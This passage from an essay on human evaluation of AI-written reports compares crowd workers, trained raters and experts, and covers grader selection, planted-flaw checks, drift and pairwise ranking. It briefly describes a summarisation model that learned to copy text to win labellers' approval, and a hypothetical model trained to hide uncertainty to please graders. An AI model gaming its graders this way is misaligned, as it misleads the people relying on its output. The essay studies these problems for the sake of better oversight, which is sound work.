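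The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than recent models did. Some of the disagreement among the workers came from the texts, because they were more divided over the texts that also divided the students. Half the texts they saw were also those the models disagreed on most, which makes the sample unusually hard. The students had no training and hadn't discussed difficult cases, so the study compares crowd workers with attentive readers, not with trained raters.

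### How reliable a crowd can be

CrowdRAG-25 offers the best recent case for crowd grading. Five judges compared each pair of answers on seven questions, including which covered more of the topic, which was easier to follow and which was better overall. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.19 at first. Gienapp and colleagues then estimated each judge's competence from the pattern of judgements and removed roughly the worst quarter, which raised agreement to 0.41. Leaving out the roughly 20% of pairs on which the judges mostly failed to reach a majority raised it to 0.48. The researchers consider the corrected results reliable, and better than those from a smaller trial in which judges scored answers one at a time, where agreement was 0.21.

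Both corrections remove disagreement, so some rise in agreement was almost inevitable. To check whether the discarded pairs were really too close to call, three members of the research team judged 30 of them. They also failed to agree (0.03), which supports that explanation. But the team didn't compare the crowd with experts on the remaining pairs, so the study shows that a filtered crowd can judge fairly consistently, but not whether experts would give the same verdicts.

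The experiment also collected fairly quick impressions. Judges read the 15 pairs in a questionnaire, about 7,500 words in total, and answered 105 questions in 25 minutes. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it would have required a close comparison with the sources. A crowd might well agree on which water-mains report is easier to follow, but this experiment gives no reason to think it would notice a recommendation that goes beyond the evidence.

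### A different idea of quality

Graders can work carefully and still reward the wrong thing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of Stiennon's project, the researchers outsourced the labelling to Scale AI. Labellers read a Reddit post and chose the best of four summaries. Scale mixed in questions with known answers and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

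The model trained on these choices became what the paper calls a "smart copier". On Reddit posts, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons, but the researchers had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words.

The paper suggests two explanations for the labellers' preference for copied sentences. The first is that they were following incomplete instructions, which told them to penalise invented information but not copying. Copied sentences are usually true to the source, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 copied summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The second is that labellers were saving effort, because copying is easy to check and someone who looked mainly for copied text could work quickly.

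Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the labellers closely. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions. New labellers saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The raw agreement figures from the two projects aren't comparable, because a guesser matches someone else's choice 25% of the time with four summaries and 50% with two. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, makes the comparison fairer.

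| | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Researcher with researcher | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the second task probably wasn't much easier, but labellers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. This is good evidence that close management can get outside labellers to agree more closely with the people who run a project, at least on short summaries. The second project changed the instructions, feedback and data collection all at once, so we can't tell which change worked.

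The 2019 labellers agreed with one another 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers. Carelessness alone would have lowered both figures, so the labellers may have shared a different idea of a good summary. The margins of error make this tentative. Also, on another task in the same paper, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labellers agreed slightly more with the researchers than with one another.

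### Subject knowledge

Missing knowledge is harder to fix. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators. Both groups rated translated news articles one short segment at a time, on a scale from 0 to 6, and could see the rest of the article. Another group of professionals marked each error and its severity. Each language pair had ten translations of the same articles, some by people and some by machines. The table shows how several of these translations ranked.

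| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals, same scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, first human version | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, second human version | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, the crowd's favourite machine | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Linguists produced the German paraphrase by rewording existing translations as much as they could. Professionals recognised it as correct and ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think the crowd preferred literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. The crowd also distinguished less between good and bad translations. Its average scores for the ten German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

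The professionals may also have tried harder, and each segment got three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Both groups used the same rating scale, so the scale can't explain the difference. Freitag and colleagues found an equally striking mismatch between the error-marking and the official English–German ranking from a 2020 translation competition, but this is weak evidence about crowds because researchers and translators supplied the official ratings.

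Better pay can get more effort from raters, and training can teach them to apply a standard. Stiennon's results suggest that training can also correct raters' idea of quality, provided the organiser can explain the right one. But neither pay nor training gives raters subject expertise. A trained rater can learn to check whether the water-mains report states how long new pipes will last, but judging whether 100 years is plausible in the city's soil takes an engineer, or someone with long experience of engineering evidence.

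This may explain why some developers now hire specialists. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts that the general public could understand, and their labellers needed no professional background. For *GDPval* in 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts from each occupation instead. Academic researchers have also recruited experts for whole reports and papers, as Lee and colleagues did with scientists.

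These examples suggest a shift from generalists to specialists as models take on harder work, but they don't show how widespread it is. The two OpenAI projects differ in purpose as well as date, since Stiennon's labellers produced training data and Patwardhan's experts measured what finished models could do. Developers may still use generalists for most routine grading.

### Graders who use chatbots

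A grader can also hand the work to a chatbot. Gienapp and colleagues faced this problem with the 34 freelancers who wrote the human answers for CrowdRAG-25. They banned language models, recorded the writers' keystrokes and replayed the writing of every answer. They treated sudden jumps in length, perfectly even typing and a lack of corrected typos as suspicious. In a pilot study, they caught several people using chatbots. In the main study, writers had to redo 86 answers, and the final collection contains 903. The 86 include spam as well as suspected use of writing tools, so the number isn't an estimate of chatbot use.

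Chatbot use is harder to detect among graders, because a grade may be a single click that leaves no typing to inspect. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their crowd survey, which prevents the easiest way of using a chatbot but wouldn't stop someone from photographing the screen. Donhauser and colleagues prohibited outside help but couldn't rule out that students or crowd workers had used chatbots. None of these studies measured how common chatbot use is among graders.

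Chatbot use can make grades look better than they are. In Donhauser's study, five runs of the same model agreed with one another far more than people did. If several crowd graders paste a report into the same chatbot, their verdicts will probably agree too, and a method that infers competence from agreement may then rate them above graders who read the report themselves. If an organiser uses these grades to validate an automated judge, the judge's apparent agreement with people may partly be agreement with another model.

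Long reports make it more tempting to have a chatbot do the grading. The water-mains report takes 20 minutes to read at 300 words a minute, while pasting it into a chatbot takes seconds. A crowd grader paid per task would gain most from this. A trained rater on an hourly wage has less to gain, and regular conversations about difficult cases give the organiser a chance to notice someone who can't explain a verdict. But hourly pay doesn't prevent raters from using a chatbot, and one with a monthly quota could be just as tempted as a crowd grader.

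### From crowd studies to oversight

Nearly all of these comparisons used short texts.

| Study | What graders judged |
|---|---|
| Donhauser and colleagues | Single sentences |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Freitag and colleagues | Short segments, with the article available |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Stories of up to 150 words |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Answers of about 250 words |

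The water-mains report is 24 times as long as an answer in CrowdRAG-25 and 40 times as long as one of Karpinska's stories. Greater length probably widens the difference in effort between crowd graders and trained raters, because skipping saves a grader more time. It probably also makes subject knowledge more important, because a reader needs to know which of several hundred claims the recommendation depends on. The experiments don't directly show either effect, and no comparable measurement exists for crowd graders and trained raters reading reports this long.

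Trained oversight raters probably make fewer errors than the crowd results suggest. They are paid by the hour, get regular feedback and could lose their jobs, so a crowd worker who spends 13 seconds on a story is a poor model for them. On short summaries, Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

However, this high agreement doesn't show that the standard is right. The trial selected people who judged as the researchers did, and the feedback then brought their judgments even closer. If the researchers have a blind spot, this process passes it on to every rater and may screen out the people who would have noticed it. Agreement reached through discussion raises the same doubt. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing comparisons, which may mean that they corrected mistakes or that one person persuaded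 the other.

Suppose a guideline tells raters to reward reports that make a firm recommendation. Every trained rater may then prefer a report that confidently recommends replacing a city's water mains to one that correctly warns that the repair records are too incomplete to decide. The raters would agree very closely, and a model trained on their grades would learn to hide uncertainty.

Adding raters doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Suppose their guideline leads all trained raters to misjudge the same 10% of reports, and independent mistakes lower each rater's overall accuracy to 85%. A majority vote of three is then right 89% of the time, and no number of raters can exceed 90%. Eleven crowd graders who are each right 70% of the time would reach 92% if they erred independently. But crowd graders also share mistakes, such as overrating fluent prose, and then the advantage of a larger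 crowd disappears.

An organiser can test for shared mistakes by giving some reports to people who have never seen the guideline. Domain experts are most useful for the water mains, because they can tell whether a disagreement comes from their own preference or a fault in the guideline. Asking more raters from the same training programme would mainly measure how well the programme worked.

### Whom to employ

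Crowd graders suit many of the separate checks and simple comparisons of short texts. They're fast, and cheap for small items. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 for three people to label a sentence and got each set of labels within two days, while students took several weeks. The price advantage may shrink for a long report, since a crowd grader who reads all of it should be paid for that time, and the organiser then has to discard more of the work.

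Trained raters are the better choice when a developer needs many judgements by a standard that it can explain. They could compare hundreds of reports on whether each one answers the brief, explains its assumptions and states what is still unknown. Training takes time to set up, so it makes little sense for a council with only one report to grade. The organiser needs domain experts to judge the recommendation itself, preferably ones with some practice at grading. If only one engineer is available, trained raters can read the report first and pass on the claims that seem to matter most.

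Neither expertise nor training is an advantage when an organiser wants to know how ordinary users react. If the city plans to send a summary of the report to every household, a resident who finds it confusing hasn't made a mistake. Teaching residents a guideline first would replace the reaction the city wants to measure. *TuringAdvice* used a crowd for a similar reason, since its texts were advice on everyday situations and the aim was to learn which advice people found helpful.

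The graders still have to resemble the users. Of the 21 labellers who answered Stiennon's survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, so their reactions would be a poor guide to what residents of a particular city understand. The organiser also has to check that the graders have read the text. But disagreement here can reflect real differences between readers. Karpinska's workers agreed hardly better than chance about how likable a story was, and even careful readers can differ over that. If half the residents understand the summary and half don't, the city should report the split and rewrite the summary rather than take a majority vote.

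A favourable reaction is also no evidence that the recommendation is right. Residents may like a report because it recommends new pipes in every street, even though four-fifths of the network doesn't need them.

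## Selecting, training and monitoring graders

Hiring an engineer doesn't guarantee good grading, because she may know pipes well and still skim the financing section. An organiser can select people who already grade well or train the people they have. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate strategies. A careful project uses both, then keeps checking the graders while they work.

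### The order of the steps

Suppose a developer wants 20 people to grade several hundred policy reports, including the one on water mains. It could proceed like this:

1. Candidates take a qualification task. They grade a short report whose main faults the organiser already knows, and the organiser hires those who find most of the faults and explain them clearly.
2. The organiser gives them a written guideline with several graded reports and the reasons for each grade. Borderline examples are the most useful, since few people need help with a terrible report.
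3. Everyone grades the same five new reports without conferring.
4. The graders discuss where they differed and why. The organiser rewrites any passage of the guideline that two people understood differently.
5. Everyone grades five more reports, again alone.
6. Live work begins, with a few hidden checks among the real reports.
7. Every few weeks, graders receive some early reports again, so the organiser can see whether their standards have drifted.

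People have to work alone in the first trial, or the organiser may learn only what the most persuasive person thinks. The second trial needs new reports because everyone learned the agreed grades for the old ones in the discussion. Five reports are still a small test, since two people who accept or reject at random will agree on at least four of them 19% of the time, so the graders' reasons matter as much as their verdicts.

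Examination boards follow a similar routine with essays. Senior examiners first agree on marks for a set of scripts (candidates' answers). The other examiners mark practice scripts, discuss them at a standardisation meeting and then mark more scripts alone to qualify. During live marking, the board slips in "seeds", scripts that the senior examiners have already marked. If an examiner's marks on these stray too far from the senior examiners' marks, the board stops that examiner's work and may have others re-mark the scripts. Some boards also have two examiners mark the same script, and a senior examiner adjudicates if the marks are far apart.

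When an exam board does this work, it applies to thousands of answers to the same question. Policy reports vary much more, so someone who qualified by grading reports on water mains may grade a report on pensions badly.

### A selection test that produced agreement

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of articles. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Candidates read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as coherence and faithfulness to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on all six, and their answers were compared with the researchers' own. The last article contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers, which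 exposed people who weren't reading.

The best candidates went on to an endurance task, which took about an hour and involved rating 40 summaries.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker it found. Eight of the twelve then completed a further task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534. For 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements, it was 0.080, and excluding hurried and occasional workers hardly changed it. A statistical filter on the finished work raised alpha above 0.534, but only at a setting that left 12 of the 30 items with no grades.

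The selection procedure achieved agreement, but it is unclear whether the selected workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether their judgement was fairly good or very bad. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' (0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' standard wasn't entirely idiosyncratic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correctness and suggest adding a separate check for it.

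They also report that the workers agreed with each other more than did three researchers who did the endurance task. The highest kappa between two workers was 0.55, against 0.268 between two researchers. But twelve workers make 66 pairs and three researchers make three, so the workers had many more chances to produce a high figure.

One of the twelve workers probably hadn't read most of the articles. In the timing logs, this person usually submitted scores in less time than reading the article would normally take. The worker had passed the endurance task because it only required people to finish. Without this worker, agreement on that task rises from 0.396 to 0.454. For a 6,000-word report, an organiser would do better to ask something that only a careful reader can answer, such as which assumption the recommendation depends on most.

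Long reports also make this kind of search expensive. If 200 candidates each spent an hour on a trial report at the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid their experts, the wages would come to $6,200, or more than $500 per grader if 12 were selected. It makes sense to screen candidates with a two-page extract first and give the full report only to those who do well.

### What a few examples can teach

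A little training might replace such wasteful selection. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* tested this in 2021 by asking Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or GPT-3 had written a passage, a question with a known answer. Each worker judged five passages of a little over 100 words. Some first received longer instructions. Others practised on three passages and saw the right answers with explanations, and a further group practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

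| Training | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Longer instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Three practice passages | 55% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall, and the difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice passages also made workers much more confident and drew their attention to content, doubling the share of comments about it from 25% to 50%. An organiser who judged the training by the graders' confidence, or by how sensible their reasons sounded, would have thought it a success. Agreement between workers stayed very low, and higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy.

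These results come from GPT-3, an old model, and from training that lasted minutes, and recognising who wrote a text is a different skill from judging how good it is. A later study, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), found that such people recognised machine-written articles very well without special training or feedback. A majority vote of five of them was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. The two studies used different models and texts, so comparing them doesn't measure how much experience helps, but it does suggest that long practice can teach people things that three examples can't.

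### Junior and senior instructors

Longer training doesn't remove disagreement either. For *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) collected research proposals that computer science students wrote for a university course. Grading one proposal took an instructor one to two hours, so the work is much closer to grading a policy report than most crowd tasks are. Two instructors independently scored each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria.

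The first grades came during the course, mostly from junior instructors, who were student helpers with a completed bachelor's thesis. This group graded some proposals together at the start and met weekly to discuss difficult cases. The second grades came after the course, mostly from senior instructors, who were doctoral researchers. They had the same guideline as the first group, plus a recorded calibration video and a discussion with experienced members of that group.

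Alpha, which measures agreement among the instructors, averaged only 0.20. Some criteria had nearly uniform scores, which lowers alpha. A raw agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.79. By that measure, instructors agreed least about the proposals' content, especially the methodology.

The first group was also more generous, by nearly six points in total over the 36 criteria. However, the organisers had told only that group to give students the benefit of the doubt, because the students' course grades were at stake. The effect of using junior graders therefore can't be separated from the effect of that instruction.

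The instructors also graded the feedback that students wrote on one another's proposals, which allows a fairer comparison. Alpha was 0.13 when two senior instructors graded the same piece of feedback, and also 0.13 when one of the grades came from the mostly junior group. Seniority therefore probably wasn't the main source of disagreement, at least on this task.

Zyska and colleagues learned more by looking at individual criteria. One criterion was whether the proposal gave the student's name, the date and a student number. Every proposal did, and all the disagreements came from one instructor who had misunderstood the check. Another was whether the student had used the official template, and the guideline didn't specify whether renaming a chapter heading counted as a violation. A third was whether the proposal had a methodology. Some instructors accepted a very short list and others didn't.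 The organiser needs to retrain one person in the first case and rewrite the guideline in the other two, but can't tell this from the average alpha.

Research on essay examiners has found a similar limit to training. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998), Sara Weigle studied new and experienced raters of English compositions before and after training. Training made the new raters more self-consistent and less extreme, but raters still differed in severity. Consistent differences in severity are easier to handle than inconsistency, because an organiser can correct for a grader who always gives a point less than the others, as long as they have all graded some of the same reports.

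### Building checks without an answer key

Once live work begins, the organiser can check whether graders still read carefully by inserting a fault into a report and seeing whether they notice it. This works even for a policy report, which has no answer sheet.

The organiser starts with a sound version of the water-mains report, which recommends replacing the cast-iron pipes from before 1940 purely because this is cheaper over 50 years. Replacement costs $60 million, and repairing the pipes as they fail costs $85 million. The organiser then swaps the two totals in the cost section and leaves the recommendation unchanged. The report now recommends replacement as the cheaper option, although its cost section shows that replacement is more expensive. To notice this, a grader has to connect two distant sections.

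After making the swap, the organiser also has to adjust the price per kilometre, the yearly repair bills and the size of the loan, or a grader could find the problem just by checking a sum. If the report has a second argument for new pipes, such as a health risk, the swap may not undermine the recommendation. An engineer or accountant should read both versions to confirm that the original is sound and that the damaged one contains only the intended flaw.

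The organiser needs written reasons as well as grades, because a grader might reject the damaged report for its clumsy style without finding the flaw. Some graders should also get the sound version, because otherwise a grader who rejects everything would pass every check.

Suppose a grader gives the damaged report eight out of ten, letting a decisive error through. She may have skimmed the cost section, or she may have noticed the figures and taken them for a misprint, so the organiser has to ask her which it was. A single miss is also weak evidence about her ability, because a good grader who catches 80% of such flaws still misses one in five. Missing at least three out of four would be much stronger evidence, since a grader who catches 80% would do that only 3% of the time, compared with 48% for one who catches 40%. If one report in ten is a check and she grades five reports a day, four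 checks take eight working days.

If 15 of the 20 graders miss the same flaw, the guideline or the time allowance is a more likely cause than carelessness. A grader who catches the flaw might still not question an implausible pipe lifetime.

The organiser can also show a grader the sound and damaged versions side by side and ask which is better. With five such pairs, a grader who guesses has only a 3% chance of getting them all right. But the changed figures stand out when the two texts are nearly identical, so the grader can pass without following the argument. Rewording the rest of one version makes the changes less obvious. Alternatively, ten graders could read the sound version and ten the damaged one. If the average grades are 7.2 and 7.0, the group is hardly responding to a flaw that should earn the report a failing grade, though the averages won't identify the graders who missed it.

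Giving a grader an earlier report again tests only whether they grade it the same way twice. The grades can match because the grader made the same mistake both times or remembered the first grade.

The nearest equivalent of an examination board's seed is a report that a senior panel has graded. The panel members should grade it independently before they discuss it, and the organiser should use it as a check only if their first grades were close. Failing a grader over a report that divided the panel would be unfair, though such reports are very useful in training discussions. Leaving them out of the checks makes the checks easier than the real work, which includes many reports that would have divided the panel.

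The flaws have to vary, whatever the mix. If several checks use a reversed cost comparison, graders will learn to pass them by reading only the cost table.

### Detecting drift

Standards can shift so slowly that nobody notices. Graders get used to a common fault and stop penalising it, or weekly discussions change how everyone reads the guideline. If all 20 graders become more lenient together, they'll still agree with one another, so agreement figures won't reveal the change.

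Having graders regrade old reports will show whether their standard has shifted. Suppose they gave ten reports an average of 6.1 in March and 6.8 in June. Since the reports are the same, the graders have become more lenient. Without this check, a developer who saw grades on new reports rise by 0.7 might conclude that its model had improved. Graders may remember reports they have read, so it helps to include some that other people graded in March.

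An organiser who finds drift can take the graders back through the original examples and have them regrade the reports received since the last satisfactory check. Sometimes the new standard is better, for instance because graders have learned to spot a trick the model uses. In that case, the organiser should revise the guideline and regrade the old reports, or at least stop comparing grades from before and after the change.

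### Agreement at the expense of judgement

All these steps push graders towards one standard, but some of their differences are worth keeping. Suppose an engineer gives the water-mains report an eight because its break forecasts are excellent, and an economist gives it a five because it never considers what else the city could do with the money. If they talk it over and both settle on seven, agreement improves, but the council no longer learns that the report forecasts breaks well and ignores other uses of the money, which is the most useful thing the two graders could have told it. Hidden checks against a panel add to the pressure, since a grader whose job depends on matching the panel will be tempted to predict its grade. Examination boards can accept this more easily than a city deciding whether to dig up its streets, because they owe candidates equal treatment and can let the senior examiners'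 mark define the right one.

Much disagreement, however, comes from mistakes rather than different values, as when the instructor misread the criterion on names and dates. Correcting such mistakes makes the real differences easier to see. The organiser can protect those differences by keeping the grades from before the discussion and letting graders change a grade only if they can name the fact or guideline passage they overlooked. If the engineer and the economist still differ, the council can read both verdicts. A developer that needs one grade for training can decide openly how much cost should count. Planted flaws also help, because a recommendation that contradicts its own figures is wrong whatever a grader values.

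This reply has limits. If 19 graders accept that new pipes will last 100 years and one engineer insists on 60, she may be mistaken, or she may be the only one who knows the city's soil. The person who has to decide between these explanations probably also wrote the guideline. A junior grader who wants to agree with a senior one can usually cite some overlooked fact as the reason. Planted flaws test graders only on faults that an organiser knows how to plant. The organiser can reverse a cost comparison, but has no similar method for making a report slightly less original or its advice slightly less wise. For those qualities, the organiser may have little besides agreement among graders to go on.

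## Choosing between scores, rankings and side-by-side comparisons

After finding good graders, an organiser must decide what to ask them for. Someone who has read the whole water-mains report can score it, accept or reject it against a stated standard, rank it among other reports, say which of two reports is better, or write a review. These are all holistic judgements, but they provide different information and take different amounts of time.

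| Form | Reading time per grader | What the organiser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of ten | 20 minutes | Roughly how good the grader thinks the report is |
| Accept or reject | Up to 20 minutes | Whether the report is good enough to use |
| Pairwise comparison | 40 minutes | Which of two reports is better |
| Ranking of three | 60 minutes | The order of three reports |
| Written review | 20 minutes, plus writing | What is wrong with the report and why it matters |

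These times allow 20 minutes to read each report, with nothing left over for checking a figure or rereading a passage.

Scores are convenient because an organiser can average them and track them over time. But two graders with the same opinion of a report may give it a six and an eight, and neither number shows whether the report is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, for example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, and the best models scored 65% on average. A manager can't tell from that figure alone whether a typical piece of work needed an hour of corrections or had to be redone.

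An accept-or-reject verdict answers the manager's question, as long as the organiser has written down what "acceptable" means. It can also save time, because a grader can stop reading at the first fatal flaw, though accepting a report still requires reading all of it. But a report that narrowly fails gets the same verdict as a hopeless one, so verdicts are little help to a developer trying to tell whether its failing model is improving.

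Comparisons are less affected by differences in strictness between graders, because a grader who takes a point off every report still prefers the same one. They can also help graders notice poor quality. In Karpinska's experiments, crowd workers noticed how weak GPT-2's stories were only when they saw human stories beside them. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons for an hour's reading, whereas three separate pairs would take two hours. The three comparisons from a ranking aren't independent, though, because a grader who misunderstands one report will probably misjudge both pairs that include it.

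A written review is the only form of grading an author can learn from about what to fix. Reviews are slow to write and cannot be averaged, so organisers often ask for a short justification alongside another form of grading.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

In comparative judgement, graders make many side-by-side choices, and the organiser uses them to place all the outputs on one scale. Comparing every output with every other soon takes too long. Twenty reports make 190 pairs, and at 40 minutes a pair, judging each pair once would take 127 hours. Organisers therefore collect judgements on only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

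The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a number for its strength. If report A has strength a and report B has strength b, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two reports of equal strength each win half the time. To calculate strengths from results, the organiser rearranges the formula: a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's share of the wins. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If B also beats a third report, C, 70% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Real results never fit perfectly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

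Leaderboards often present the same model in different units, as Elo scores, named after a chess rating system. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points.

The model assumes that a single number can describe each report for every grader. Suppose an engineer ranks three water-mains reports A, B, C, an accountant ranks them B, C, A, and a councillor ranks them C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model therefore gives all three reports the same strength and predicts even odds for every pair. An organiser who looked only at these results would think the graders saw no difference between the reports, although each had a firm order of preference. The basic model also assumes that comparisons are independent, that reading order has no effect and that ties don't occur.

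Even a perfect fit doesn't show whether any of the reports is good enough. The predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths, so adding five to every strength changes none of them, and no point on the scale marks where a report becomes acceptable. A can beat B 70% of the time when both are excellent or when both would mislead the council. To find out which, the organiser needs to include something of known quality in the comparisons, such as a consultant's report that the city has already acted on with good results.

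### What preferences between research reports can show

Hwang and colleagues tested how much one can learn about long research reports from pairwise preferences. Their automated judge scored reports on computer science questions by averaging four metrics: how many of the necessary points a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, and two measures of whether the citations support the claims. Five experts, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree, read reports from six systems, three at a time, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by their own preference, with ties allowed. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports, with two opinions on each.

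The experts agreed on 55.0% of these pairs. The reported 82.9% agreement would be consistent with giving full credit when only one expert declared a tie. In that case, only one expert declared a tie on about 28% of pairs, and the two chose opposite winners on about 17%. Half credit can't explain the higher figure, because even half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would bring the total only to 77.5%.

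Agreement among the experts depended heavily on which systems they were comparing. It was 73.1% for the two systems furthest apart in quality and 55.3% for the best two. The automated judge's agreement with the experts varied even more, from 83.7% for the first pair of systems to 43.4% for the second. An agreement figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to the graders in another, unless the outputs in both studies differed in quality by about as much.

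To find out what the preferences were useful for, Hwang and colleagues compared them with the judge's scores at two levels. At the system level, they averaged the results and checked whether people and the judge ranked the six systems in the same order. At the instance level, they checked whether people and the judge agreed about individual reports. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

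| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| System level | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System level, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Instance level | 0.25 | 0.36 |

System rankings are more accurate than single comparisons because averaging removes random errors. A grader who picks the better of two reports only 60% of the time is little help to a council choosing between two reports. Over 100 questions, though, the same grader has about a 97% chance of preferring the better system in most comparisons. Averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. The judge ranked the research assistant Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. The high correlations in the second row come from leaving Elicit out, but dropping the system with the largest mismatch was bound to raise them.

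Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are a good way to rank systems but a poor way to assess single reports or single metrics. They work poorly for metrics because they don't show why an expert preferred a report. The experts in this study weighed the four metrics differently and also responded to other qualities, such as organisation and flow.

A second version of the task addressed this by asking experts about each quality separately. Before ranking the reports overall, they marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated on a five-point scale whether each report covered everything they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This took 90 minutes for three reports, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for the ranking alone. On one set of 60 pairs, the judge's coverage score matched the experts' overall preference only 25.0% of the time but matched their coverage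 ratings 58.3% of the time. Comparing the score only with overall preferences would have led someone to wrongly reject the coverage metric.

### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues ran this longer task in two settings to see whether deeper knowledge changes people's judgement. In the near-expert setting, four experts chose benchmark questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

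| | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 25 |
| Pairs of reports | 60 | 75 |
| Judge matched overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Judge matched ratings of relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Judge matched ratings of how fully citations supported claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

They read these results as a sign that the automated judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. That's plausible, since someone who knows a literature well may expect more support for a claim than a general reader does, but the samples are too small to establish it. The gap of 7.7 points in overall preference comes from 39 matches out of 60 and 43 out of 75, and its 95% interval runs from about −9 to 24 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each ranking of three supplied three pairs, which aren't independent. The settings also differed in more than expertise, since the questions were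 new, a fifth expert joined, and another system replaced Elicit.

A follow-up covered 151 passages where an expert and the judge had disagreed about relevance. The experts saw the judge's reasoning, where it was available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 passages as independent, and they came from 20 reports and at most five people.

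### Comparing models with professionals

The experts in that study compared AI systems with one another, whereas *GDPval*, by Patwardhan and colleagues, used a person's work as the reference point. Professionals ranked unlabelled work and explained their choices. In the published set of 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the task, and a grader seeing it for the first time took 109 minutes to judge the results, more than a quarter as long.

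A win rate means more when the comparison is with an experienced professional's work, since matching that is a respectable standard, but it still doesn't show whether the model's work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took pieces of GPT-5's work that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the first grader and judged the model's work better. The most common rating, which must have made up about half the total, was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. So a client could have used many of the pieces that lost. A model could also win because the professional's work was unusually poor.

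In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that by February 2026 the top figure was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. They caution that little is known about how graders compare outputs, and in particular whether graders judge as a paying customer would or respond to superficial features.

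### Asking whether a client would accept the work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked graders to judge work as a customer would. They collected 240 freelance projects, including product designs, floor plans, videos and data analysis, which had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. AI agents attempted the same projects from the same briefs. The researchers first tried grading with detailed rubrics, but some work satisfied the rubric and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design.

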